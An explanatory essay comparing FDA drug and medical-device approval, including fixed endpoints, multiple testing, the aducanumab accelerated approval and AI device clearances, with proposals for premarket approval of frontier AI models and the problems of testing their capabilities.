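# Premarket approval for AI models and the problem of fixed evaluation endpoints

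## How drug and device approval works, and what is tested in an AI model

Under premarket approval, a firm may not release a product until a government body has reviewed evidence about it and approved it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires it for new drugs and high-risk medical devices. Since about 2017, lawyers, computer scientists and company heads have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, collects several of these proposals in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). One came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable systems and require them to pass specific tests before release.

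*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for rules that require testing and let the government veto a product based on the results. Many laws require testing without a veto or licensing without a test. Under approval regulation, the veto gives firms a reason to run experiments they would otherwise skip, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve the product.

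### From laboratory to market

A firm with a promising drug starts with laboratory and animal studies. Before it gives the drug to people, it must send the FDA an Investigational New Drug application with the animal toxicity data, the manufacturing details and the plans for the trials. Reviewers have 30 days to respond. They can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, volunteers would face unreasonable risk or the investigators lack qualifications. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, holds are rare, and reviewers more often send comments on the design. Trials then run in three phases, for which the agency gives these typical figures:

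| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Side effects, early signs of benefit | About 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, less common side effects | 25–30% |

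Multiplying the shares shows that about six of every hundred drugs that enter Phase I complete Phase III.

The sponsor, the firm that runs or pays for the tests, then files a New Drug Application. The application must contain reports on every study, from animal tests to Phase III trials, along with the data, the analyses and a proposed label. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, a companion guide to drug review, reviewers have 6 to 10 months to decide once they have a complete file. A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies, and a supervisor checks each reviewer's work. If the evidence raises difficult questions, the agency may call an advisory committee of outside experts, which also hears from the public. The review team makes a recommendation, and a senior official then decides whether to approve the drug, reject it or require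 more studies.

The sponsor's duties continue after approval because a Phase III trial is too small to find rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 1,500 people has about an 86 per cent chance of seeing no cases. So the FDA can order further studies (Phase IV), collect reports of adverse events, change the label or take the drug off the market. The AI Now Institute judges these later powers much weaker than the power to withhold approval. A firm has more reason to cooperate while it is waiting to enter the market than once it is selling.

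### Approval for a use

The FDA approves a drug for an indication, rather than for any use people may make of it. An indication is a particular disease in particular patients, under the conditions on the label. The broader term "intended use" also covers devices. The statutory test for a drug is whether qualified experts could responsibly conclude that "the drug will have the effect it purports or is represented to have" under the labeled conditions.

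Safety also depends on the use. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) points out that every drug has adverse effects. A drug is therefore safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the labelled use, and a riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. The FDA never approved thalidomide as a sedative, and in countries that allowed it, pregnant women who took it for morning sickness had children with severe birth defects. In 1998 the agency approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls on who could receive it. Without a specified use, a reviewer could not have judged whether thalidomide's benefits outweighed its risks.

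Doctors may still prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, but the firm may not promote those uses. To add a second indication to the label, the firm must submit evidence for that one too.

### What makes an endpoint fixed

An endpoint is the outcome a trial measures to decide whether a product worked or did harm. The FDA prefers clinical endpoints, which reflect how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". It will accept a surrogate endpoint, a substitute such as tumour size, if the sponsor can show scientifically why it should predict the real benefit. Some surrogates support only accelerated approval, which is early and conditional.

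To fix an endpoint, the sponsor has to write down before the data arrive which event counts, how to measure it, what the pass mark is, and how to analyse the results.

In a hypothetical trial, a firm tests a pill for people who have just had a heart attack. It enrols 2,000 patients and randomly assigns half to the pill and half to a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who has which. The endpoint is death from any cause within twelve months, which investigators will establish from death registers. The pill passes if it meets the usual standard in drug trials, which is that a result this favourable would occur by chance no more than 2.5 per cent of the time if the pill did nothing. The analysis plan specifies the statistical test and how to count patients who stopped taking the pill or whom the investigators lost track of. Under a standard test, if 200 of the 1,000 patients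 on the placebo die, the pill passes with 166 deaths and fails with 167.

Now suppose the pill is inert. At the end of the year, 200 patients have died in the dummy group and 196 in the pill group, which is far from a pass. But the investigators also recorded nine other outcomes, from strokes to quality of sleep. One was hospital admissions for chest pain, with 80 in the dummy group and 57 in the pill group. Taken alone, that difference clears the 2.5 per cent mark. A sponsor allowed to choose its endpoint after the trial could announce that the drug cuts these admissions by more than a quarter.

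False benefits that arise by chance are common when a trial tests several endpoints. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the arithmetic. If each of *n* independent endpoints has a 97.5 per cent chance of correctly showing no benefit, the chance that at least one shows a false benefit is 1 − 0.975ⁿ. That is 2.5 per cent for one endpoint, about 5 per cent for two, 7 per cent for three and 22 per cent for ten. The true increase is often smaller because outcomes in the same patients tend to move together. Testing several doses, age groups or time points also raises the chance of a false benefit, and twenty independent tests would bring it to about 40 per cent.

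A sponsor can test ten endpoints honestly if it declares all ten beforehand and accepts a stricter threshold for each. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 2.5 per cent threshold equally among them, so each endpoint must meet a threshold of 0.25 per cent. In the invented trial, the pill would then have needed 49 or fewer admissions to pass, so a result of 57 would have failed.

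A trial can use a bad measurement even if its plan was written in advance. The FDA gives the example of a trial that measures how far patients can walk in six minutes. If the drug has noticeable effects, patients and staff can guess who is taking it, and the guess may change how hard patients try.

FDA staff and manufacturers agree on endpoints disease by disease, as the AI Now Institute describes. The endpoints are "fixed" in that products for the same disease are tested on much the same measure, though that measure can change over time. Regulators will judge the next heart drug by much the same count of deaths, heart attacks and strokes as the last one, so they can compare the two.

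For decades, the FDA by default required two successful trials to approve a drug. Prasad and Makary (2026), then senior officials at the agency, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough. They acknowledge that a second trial cuts an inert substance's chance of passing from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, but argue that biological knowledge about how a drug works now provides much of that protection. Practice had changed before the announcement. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that since 2017 new drugs have most often been supported by a single study.

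How much this matters depends on how many of the drugs entering trials work. Suppose one in ten does, and a trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time. Of 1,000 candidates, a single trial passes 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones, so about a fifth of the approvals are mistakes. If each drug must pass two trials, 81 good drugs and fewer than one useless drug get through. When there is only one trial, supporting evidence has to make up the difference. Under the June 2026 draft, the FDA may ask for a stricter pass mark where there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work, and may accept a looser one in some other settings. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the draft may shift the burden onto the agency to justify a second trial. The draft still requires the sponsor to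 specify its main analysis in advance.

### Evidence from an interested party

Most of the evidence in a drug application comes from the sponsor, which profits from approval, so the approval process includes checks on the sponsor.

Public registration protects a trial's endpoint by letting anyone compare the outcome a firm promised with the one it reported. A 2007 law requires sponsors to enter most trials beyond Phase I in a federal database, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and to name the primary outcome there. The law also requires sponsors to post results, generally within a year of the trial's completion. Compliance is poor. Kaplan found that the average time to posting exceeded the legal limit across the studies behind drugs approved from 2016 to 2024.

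The FDA also receives records for individual patients, in addition to the sponsor's summary. Its statisticians can rerun the analysis, try other assumptions about patients with missing data and look for oddities. FDA inspectors visit trial sites to look for evidence that somebody fabricated, manipulated or withheld data.

The agency backs its inspections with penalties. It can reject an application, withdraw an approval based on false data, bar an investigator from testing drugs, or suspend review of a firm's other applications until the firm has dealt with the fraud. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies also have a commercial reason to keep reviewers' trust, because they earn most from their newest products and will bring the next one to the same reviewers.

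These checks work better against fraud than against a trial design that favors the product. Prasad and Makary concede that critics have faulted the FDA for letting firms compare new drugs with older ones that American patients no longer take. A sponsor can make such a comparison with an honest protocol and perfect records. Since 1992 firms have also paid fees that fund the review of their own applications, and the AI Now Institute believes this gives industry leverage over the agency.

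### Three routes for devices

The FDA sorts medical devices by risk and requires stronger evidence for riskier ones. Under the 510(k) route, a firm shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market, often without a clinical trial. The De Novo route is for low- to moderate-risk devices that have no such equivalent. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, other firms can cite that device as the existing one in their own 510(k) submissions. The premarket approval (PMA) route, which is the closest to drug approval, covers the highest-risk class, such as implanted heart valves. The firm must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, usually with clinical data.

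### How the American regime grew

Congress built the approval system in steps, two of them after disasters. It passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906, after journalists exposed dangerous ingredients in patent medicines. The act dealt mainly with labels and did not require anyone to test a drug before selling it.

In 1937 the Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent. More than a hundred people died, including children. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* recounts that the company's only offence under the law at the time was to call the product an "elixir", a word reserved for drugs containing ethanol. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made firms submit evidence of safety before marketing a drug. The requirement was still weak, because a firm could sell its drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

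Thalidomide led to the third step, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve the drug for the American market, a decision the agency commemorates in *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. The amendments required substantial evidence, from adequate and well-controlled studies, that a drug works for its intended use. They also required a firm to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug, whereas the agency's silence had previously counted as approval.

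Congress did not have today's trial methods when it wrote that standard. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA's requirements developed alongside pharmacology and experimental practice, and that cancer researchers did much to shape the phased trial. A country therefore does not need a mature set of endpoints before it starts an approval regime. Drug regulators did, however, have outcomes such as death or recovery on which to base their measures.

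### What developers test in an AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A model can therefore leave the category without changing, when others overtake it. Carpenter and Ezell add that such systems are usually expensive to develop, open to both good use and misuse, and risky for society at large.

A general-purpose model has no equivalent of a drug's indication, since the same model may draft contracts, write software and answer questions about viruses. The AI Now Institute therefore thinks drug-style review fits a finished application, such as a program that reads X-rays, better than the underlying model, whose full range of uses nobody can list. This argument is persuasive for assessing benefit but less so for assessing harm, because a regulator can name a few grave dangers and check for those, whatever else the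 model does.

Developers already run similar tests, called capability evaluations, to find out what an AI model can do, especially things that could cause serious harm. Testers may ask the model about handling dangerous pathogens, or have it try to break into a practice network. They may also measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than without it.

A score on such a test is closer to a surrogate endpoint than to a clinical one. The test can show that a model answers hard questions about pathogens, but any resulting illness has to be inferred. Drug sponsors can support this kind of inference with earlier trials in which researchers measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Nobody can run such trials for a catastrophe, and nobody wants to wait for one to happen to get the data.

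A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards or restrictions apply. For example, a threshold might be that the model gives a person without scientific training substantial help in making a known biological weapon. This wording doesn't specify an endpoint, so someone still has to decide which test to use and what score counts as "substantial".

The score also depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test. Testers can improve the prompts, supply tools such as a web browser, train the model further on similar tasks, or let it try again. A model that succeeds at a task in one attempt out of ten will succeed at least once in twenty independent attempts about 88 per cent of the time. Testers will therefore report very different abilities for the same model depending on how many attempts they allow.

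The sponsor of the heart trial wanted to find an effect, so the rules had to guard against repeated looks at the data. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities would usually rather find none, so the main concern is a false negative, which is easy to produce by stopping the search early. The FDA similarly warns that a drug trial that fails to show an effect has not shown that there is none, because the trial may have been too small. For an AI model the remedy is more elicitation, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed endpoint. If a regulator prescribes the prompts, tools and number of attempts, it can compare models, but the result will understate what people can do once they have better tools. If it lets testers use the best current methods, a higher score may reflect a more capable model or only a more skilful tester.

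## Aducanumab: approving a drug on a substitute measure

Accelerated approval lets a firm sell a drug before anyone has shown that it helps patients. The FDA created the route in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis (IntuitionLabs, *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026*, 2026). Many people with AIDS would have died before a trial that counted deaths was over. The agency began to approve drugs for serious diseases on a surrogate endpoint, a substitute measure, on condition that the sponsor then ran a study to confirm the expected benefit. If the study fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

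In June 2021 the FDA used this route for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease* (Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni, 2021), written by three agency officials, defends the decision and sets out the legal test. The drug must treat a serious disease that existing treatments do not adequately address, and it must promise a meaningful advantage over them. The sponsor must show that the drug changes a surrogate, and the FDA must then judge it "reasonably likely" that this change predicts a real benefit. The officials stress that the statute does not require certainty.

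That leeway covers only the link between the surrogate and clinical benefit. The sponsor still needs substantial evidence that the drug changes the surrogate, as Dunn (2021) told the agency's outside advisers in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*. Full approval based on a surrogate has a stricter standard, under which the measure must be "known to predict" clinical benefit, according to *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*.

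### Two trials of the same design

Amyloid beta is a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and many researchers believe it helps cause the disease. Aducanumab is an antibody that binds to the protein and helps clear it. Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues (2022), many of them Biogen employees, report the drug's two main trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease*. The patients were 50 to 85 years old, with early symptoms and plaque visible on a brain scan. In each trial, a third received a high dose, a third a low dose and a third a placebo, by infusion every four weeks for 76 weeks.

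Biogen had fixed the endpoint beforehand as the change after 78 weeks in a score called the CDR-SB. As *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* explains, a clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient, then rates six areas, such as memory, judgment and personal care, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe). The six ratings add up to a total between 0 and 18. Biogen enrolled enough patients to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of half a point.

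The plan also included a futility analysis, an early look at the data to decide whether to stop the trials because success had become unlikely. When about half the patients had had time to finish, statisticians calculated the chance that each trial would end in a significant result. They projected the missing data by pooling the two trials, assuming that the drug would work about equally well in each. Biogen would stop if the chance of success was below 20 per cent for both doses in both trials. The results met this rule, and Biogen halted both trials on 21 March 2019.

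The assumption was wrong, since high-dose patients in the interim data had declined 18 per cent less than placebo patients in EMERGE but 15 per cent more in ENGAGE. When the statisticians projected each trial from its own data, EMERGE had a 59 per cent chance of success and ENGAGE had none. Biogen then analysed all the data it had collected up to the day before the halt, which included about 65 per cent more observations than the interim analysis. Six months after stopping the trials, it announced that EMERGE had succeeded.

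| High dose compared with placebo, week 78 | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the trial, all groups | 1,638 | 1,647 |
| Difference in CDR-SB change (negative favours the drug) | −0.39 | 0.03 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.69 to −0.09 | −0.26 to 0.33 |
| Difference relative to placebo | 22% less decline | 2% more decline |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.012 | 0.833 |
| Difference in amyloid change on brain scans | −0.278 | −0.232 |

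In EMERGE, the placebo group worsened by 1.74 points and the high-dose group by 1.35. An inert drug would do this well only about 0.6 per cent of the time, so the trial alone comfortably meets the usual 2.5 per cent threshold. But Biogen had run two trials, and a simple average of their results gives a benefit of 0.18 points. An inert drug would match or beat that about 5 per cent of the time, which would miss the threshold.

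Budd Haeberlein and colleagues suggest that a change in dosing may explain why the two trials' results differed. Partway through, Biogen raised the high-dose target for carriers of a gene variant called ApoE ε4, who made up about two-thirds of the participants. EMERGE had enrolled more slowly, so more of its patients received the higher dose. This explanation is plausible and fits the smaller fall in amyloid in ENGAGE, but Biogen arrived at it after seeing the results. A third trial, with the full dose from the start, could have tested it.

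### The committee's vote and the FDA's decision

On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked an advisory committee whether EMERGE by itself provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain, according to Alzheimer's News Today's *FDA Committee Votes Do Not Support Aducanumab as Effective Treatment*. Members were more positive about the drug's effect on the biology of the disease, with five voting yes, none voting no and six uncertain, according to Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*. In the last vote, ten members rejected EMERGE as the primary evidence of effectiveness and one was uncertain.

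FDA officials agreed that the clinical results were not convincing enough. On 7 June 2021 the agency instead granted accelerated approval based on the reduction in amyloid seen in both trials. Dunn acknowledged that the committee had not directly discussed this route.

The fall in amyloid was large and appeared in both trials, so it was not a chance result of multiple testing. The original plan required Biogen to show that patients declined more slowly. After seeing the results, the FDA switched to accelerated approval, which required Biogen to show that plaque shrank, and the agency itself judged that this would probably help patients.

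Dunn and colleagues give two main grounds for that judgment. First, earlier antibodies against amyloid had failed to help patients, but they had removed little or no plaque, while newer ones that removed more had shown signs of benefit. Second, patients who lost brain function while waiting for another trial would not get it back. But the drug had a known risk of brain swelling or small bleeds, which scans showed in 41 per cent of treated patients and 10 per cent of those on placebo, usually without symptoms.

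Three committee members resigned in protest, according to BioSpace's *5 Accelerated Approvals Gone Wrong*. The European Medicines Agency judged that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks (*Questions and answers withdrawal application marketing authorisation Aduhelm aducanumab*), and Biogen withdrew its European application. The inspector general of the US health department later examined 24 accelerated approvals and criticised three, including aducanumab, in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers, and for two it had considered analyses that were not in the sponsor's original plan.

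### One study abandoned, another nearly finished

On the day of the approval, Cavazzoni assured the public in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease* that the agency could remove the drug from the market if it did not work as intended. The FDA required Biogen to run another randomised trial to test whether it worked. Biogen was still planning that trial, later named ENVISION, in July 2021.

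Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage of aducanumab before ENVISION had produced results. Biogen stopped trying to sell the drug in 2022, as epocrates' *Biogen discontinues Alzheimer disease drug Aduhelm* (2024) reports. On 31 January 2024, Biogen (2024) announced that it would discontinue the drug and end ENVISION, so the trial never showed whether the full dose slows the disease. The company cited the time and money the study would take and the advances likely in the field before aducanumab could win full approval, and said that safety and efficacy had played no part. The approval formally lapsed that November.

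Lecanemab, which Eisai and Biogen sell as Leqembi, also clears amyloid, and the FDA granted it accelerated approval on the same surrogate in January 2023. By then its confirmatory study, a large randomised trial called CLARITY AD, was substantially complete. The FDA accepted the result as proof of clinical benefit and granted traditional approval in July 2023, so patients and doctors had to rely on the surrogate for less than seven months.

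Lecanemab's success makes it more likely that removing amyloid helps patients, but it does not show that aducanumab helped them. Two antibodies can both clear amyloid plaque and still differ in their other effects.

### What makes a surrogate valid

A surrogate is valid if a treatment's effect on it captures the treatment's effect on the outcome that matters. Correlation between the two measures is not enough. Fever tends to rise as pneumonia gets worse, but a pill that only lowers the temperature does not treat the infection. A treatment can also cause harm that the surrogate does not measure. In February 2021, the FDA gave accelerated approval to melphalan flufenamide, a drug for multiple myeloma. In the confirmatory study, patients who took it had a higher risk of death than those on the comparison drug, and the agency withdrew the approval in 2024.

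To validate a surrogate, researchers need randomised trials that measure both it and the real outcome. Across many such trials, preferably of different drugs, larger effects on the surrogate should go with larger effects on the outcome. Comparing patients within one trial is weaker evidence, because those whose plaque shrank most may also have been healthier or tolerated more doses. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues compared patients this way and found modest correlations between plaque reduction and clinical outcome in EMERGE, but no apparent ones in ENGAGE.

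The two trials allow a rough check of whether amyloid reduction predicts clinical benefit. The high dose reduced amyloid in ENGAGE by about 83 per cent as much as in EMERGE. If the benefit were proportional, ENGAGE patients on that dose should have declined by about 0.33 points less than those on placebo. They declined by 0.03 points more, and the confidence interval extends only to 0.26 points less. EMERGE's estimate is too imprecise for this to refute the surrogate, but the mismatch means that the case for "reasonably likely" depended heavily on the trials of other antibodies.

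Cancer researchers have far more experience with surrogates, and still have trouble with them. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that *progression-free survival*, the time before a tumour grows or the patient dies, does not reliably track overall survival in most settings. *Expediting treatments in the 21st century* reports that each surrogate was used for an average of 1.1 diseases outside cancer, compared with 5.4 in cancer, so most sponsors outside cancer have had to make the case for a new one.

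### How often the later studies arrive

Sponsors have a poor record of follow-up. For drugs approved in 2008, they promised 85 postmarketing studies of all kinds and had fulfilled 26 of them five years later, according to a finding that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

The record for accelerated approvals alone is better, though confirmation is slow. The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* lists 328 of them up to the end of 2024. Pharmacy Times (2025) reports that 185, or 56 per cent, had become full approvals, and that sponsors or the agency had withdrawn 27 applications. Many of the rest are recent, since the FDA granted 205 of the 328 from 2014 onwards, but some have overdue confirmatory trials. According to IntuitionLabs, HHS OIG's 2022 review *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that sponsors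 had not completed the trials for 104 of 278 applications. Of those 104, 35 had passed their planned completion date, four of them by between five and nearly twelve years.

Regular approval does not always mean that patients benefit. AIS Health's *Studies Highlight Concerns About Accelerated Approval Pathway* describes 46 uses of cancer drugs that researchers followed for more than five years. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, but only 69 per cent of the 29 had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory study. One reason is that some confirmatory studies also measure a surrogate. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* lists this practice among the accelerated approval programme's problems.

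Withdrawal can take even longer than confirmation. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 and removed it in 2023, after its confirmatory study failed. Cancer drug approvals are now withdrawn sooner than they used to be. Among the ten uses withdrawn in the AIS Health group, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the study period.

### The 2022 reform

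Congress responded in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA may now require a confirmatory study to be under way before accelerated approval or within a set time afterwards, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*. It can also use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the sponsor does not pursue the study diligently. Sponsors must report progress about every 180 days, according to the FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*, and a council of senior officials oversees the programme.

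Starting the confirmatory study early appears to help. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that, in FDA data on cancer drugs, conversion to full approval took an average of three years if the study was already running at accelerated approval and 4.9 years if it began later. Part of that gap is the head start itself, and sponsors may also begin early when a study is easy to run.

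The FDA can choose whether to use its new power. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance on what counts as "underway", which Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Describing When a Confirmatory Trial of a Drug* (2025) summarises. The inspector general also asked the FDA to define which applications must go to the council for advice, but the agency disagreed, and the recommendation was closed in May 2026 without action. Under the new law the FDA could have made Biogen start ENVISION before selling aducanumab, but it could not have made the company finish the study once Biogen had decided to abandon the drug.

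### What an accelerated route for AI models would need

A developer might seek a similar arrangement, releasing a model based on its capability evaluations and supplying evidence about actual harm later. Low scores on those evaluations would then have to predict little harm from the release.

A regulator could only argue that test scores predict catastrophes, because Carpenter and Ezell find no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk from AI. More common harms are easier to study. For instance, a regulator could compare models' scores on hacking tests with the number of break-ins after each release. Even a close match would only be a correlation, because attackers' other tools and defenders' precautions change over the same months. Like melphalan flufenamide, a model may also cause harm in a way that nobody measured.

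A confirmatory study also needs a comparison group, which disappears once everyone can use the model. A regulator could preserve one for a while by having the developer choose early users at random, perhaps as part of a staged release like that of GPT-5.6 in 2026. This might work for studying fraud, but it would not work for a rare catastrophe. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it would take about 300 years without one to rule out a risk that high with 95 per cent confidence.

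Even a study that could detect a harm might not finish before the model is replaced. Biogen stopped ENVISION partly because it expected the field to move on, and a frontier model may have a successor within months. The study would therefore have to follow a developer's models from one version to the next, and the regulator would need the power to hold back the next model if the developer let the study lapse.

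A regulator can feasibly reverse an approval while the developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer can cut off every user at once, faster than any drug recall, although it cannot retrieve code or instructions that people have already obtained from the model. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or if someone steals them. Other people may then have copies, which do not run out as pills do. A regulator could revoke the approval and order companies to stop offering the model, but private copies would still work. Provisional approval of published weights is therefore final in practice, so a regulator would need evidence strong enough for a final decision before granting it.

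## How the FDA reviews medical devices that contain AI

Premarket review of AI is already routine for medical devices. By September 2026 the FDA's public list of authorised devices that contain AI had 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), and radiology accounted for 76 per cent of them. The agency cautions that the list is incomplete. IntuitionLabs sorted the entries by the route each maker used:

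| Route | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k), equivalence to a device already on the market | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo, low to moderate risk with no equivalent | 40 | 2.5% |
| PMA, highest risk | 21 | 1.3% |

Only about one in 77 went through the PMA route, the closest to drug approval.

### An image-reading tool under review

Early treatment of retinal damage from diabetes can save a patient's sight. LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, looks for this damage in photographs of the eye. IntuitionLabs describes it as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system, meaning no doctor has to read the image. It had no equivalent on the market, so its maker used the De Novo route.

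Suppose a second firm files a 510(k) submission for its own tool and cites LumineticsCore as the comparison device. The submission first states the tool's intended use, which is to detect diabetic eye disease in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with it, using photographs that clinic staff take with a specified camera. The tool returns one of two results, "refer to an eye specialist" or "test again in a year". The firm must show that the tool has the same intended use as LumineticsCore and that any technical differences raise no new kind of safety question.

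The firm then needs a reference standard, the method for deciding whether each patient has the disease. Here three eye specialists grade every photograph without seeing the tool's answer, and the majority decides. The firm also freezes the software before the test, including the cut-off, which is the internal score above which the tool refers a patient. A lower cut-off would catch more disease but send more healthy people to specialists, and a firm that chose the cut-off after the test could pick the one that made its results look best.

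It tests the tool on 1,000 patients:

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool refers the patient | 180 | 96 |
| Tool does not refer | 20 | 704 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the tool detects, here 180 of 200, or 90 per cent. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it correctly identifies as healthy, here 704 of 800, or 88 per cent. The firm had decided in advance that the tool would pass if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval was above 80 per cent for both measures. The intervals start at about 85 and 86 per cent, so the tool passes. Had the study included only 20 sick patients and the tool detected 18, its sensitivity would still have been 90 per cent, but the interval would have started at about 70 per cent and the tool would have failed.

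These figures hold only for patients like those in the study, a fifth of whom had the disease. In a clinic where one patient in twenty has it, the tool would refer 1,590 of every 10,000 people, and only 450 of those referred (28 per cent) would have the disease, compared with 65 per cent in the study. A reviewer could not tell how many needless referrals the tool would cause without knowing where doctors would use it.

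The narrow use makes the endpoint possible. Every input is the same sort of photograph, and every output is one of two answers that specialists can mark right or wrong. The firm can list both possible errors and their consequences before the test, and the next firm can run much the same study. Accuracy is still a substitute measure, though, because the study does not follow patients to see whether fewer lose their sight.

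### How good the evidence has been

Many authorised devices have had less testing than this. RAPS (2025), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals, reports that George Siontis and colleagues examined all 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. According to *Navigating FDA's AI Revolution*, a consultancy's summary of the same research, the makers had reported a clinical performance study for 55.9 per cent of the devices, and only 12 devices had evidence from a randomised trial. An earlier group of 691 devices had a similar record. According to IntuitionLabs, randomised trials were cited for only 1.6 per cent of them, and patient outcomes were reported for fewer than 1 per cent.

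A comparison with a good reference standard can show whether a tool reads images correctly, but a randomised trial is needed to show whether patients do better with the tool than without it. The missing performance studies are a more serious gap than the lack of randomised trials, although the public summaries may leave out data that the FDA's reviewers saw.

Makers had recalled 5.8 per cent of the 691 devices, mostly because of software problems. A recall can mean a software fix rather than the removal of a product. A fault leads to a recall only if someone notices it, and when software misses a tumour, the hospital may treat the miss as an ordinary oversight. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be and that vendors do not always keep their products working well.

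According to Medical Device Network (2025), the FDA has noted that these devices are mostly evaluated on old records or static benchmarks. Such tests give a baseline, but they aren't designed to predict how a device behaves in a working hospital.

### Approving changes in advance

A maker of AI software usually wants to retrain it as new data arrive, but a fresh submission for every version would be slow. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each new version must pass and how it will handle the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the maker can release versions that fit the plan without a new submission. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress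 authorised them. IntuitionLabs reports that by 2025, 10.2 per cent of new AI clearances included one.

For the eye tool, a plan might let the firm retrain on photographs from more clinics or add a second camera, as long as each version meets the original pass mark. It could not let the firm extend the tool to glaucoma or to children, because either change would alter the intended use and require a new submission. It also could not cover a redesign that the firm had not foreseen, because the firm and the FDA would not have agreed on how to test it.

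The plan therefore fixes the endpoint and lets the product change within limits. It has a weakness familiar to drug statisticians, which is that a firm testing many versions may choose one that scored well by luck. Suppose the firm trains twenty versions, all with a true sensitivity of 90 per cent, and tests each on 200 sick patients. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 94 per cent. The firm needs fresh or sealed test data and a limit on how often it may use them.

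### Devices that generate text

A generative device produces text or images instead of choosing from a short list of answers. Testers cannot try every question a patient might ask, and the same question can produce different replies. Rare dangerous replies, like rare side effects, are also easy to miss. To show with 95 per cent confidence that dangerous replies occur in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, testers would have to grade about 3,000 conversations and find none.

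A US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative device. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, describes a near exception. In December 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model to talk with patients under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics explains that a fixed protocol underlies the conversation, so the FDA did not clear a language model to act as a physician. UpDoc's maker had in effect narrowed the product enough to fit the ordinary 510(k) route.

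On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on products whose scope is harder to narrow. The FDA stresses on its web page that the paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for the ideas in it.

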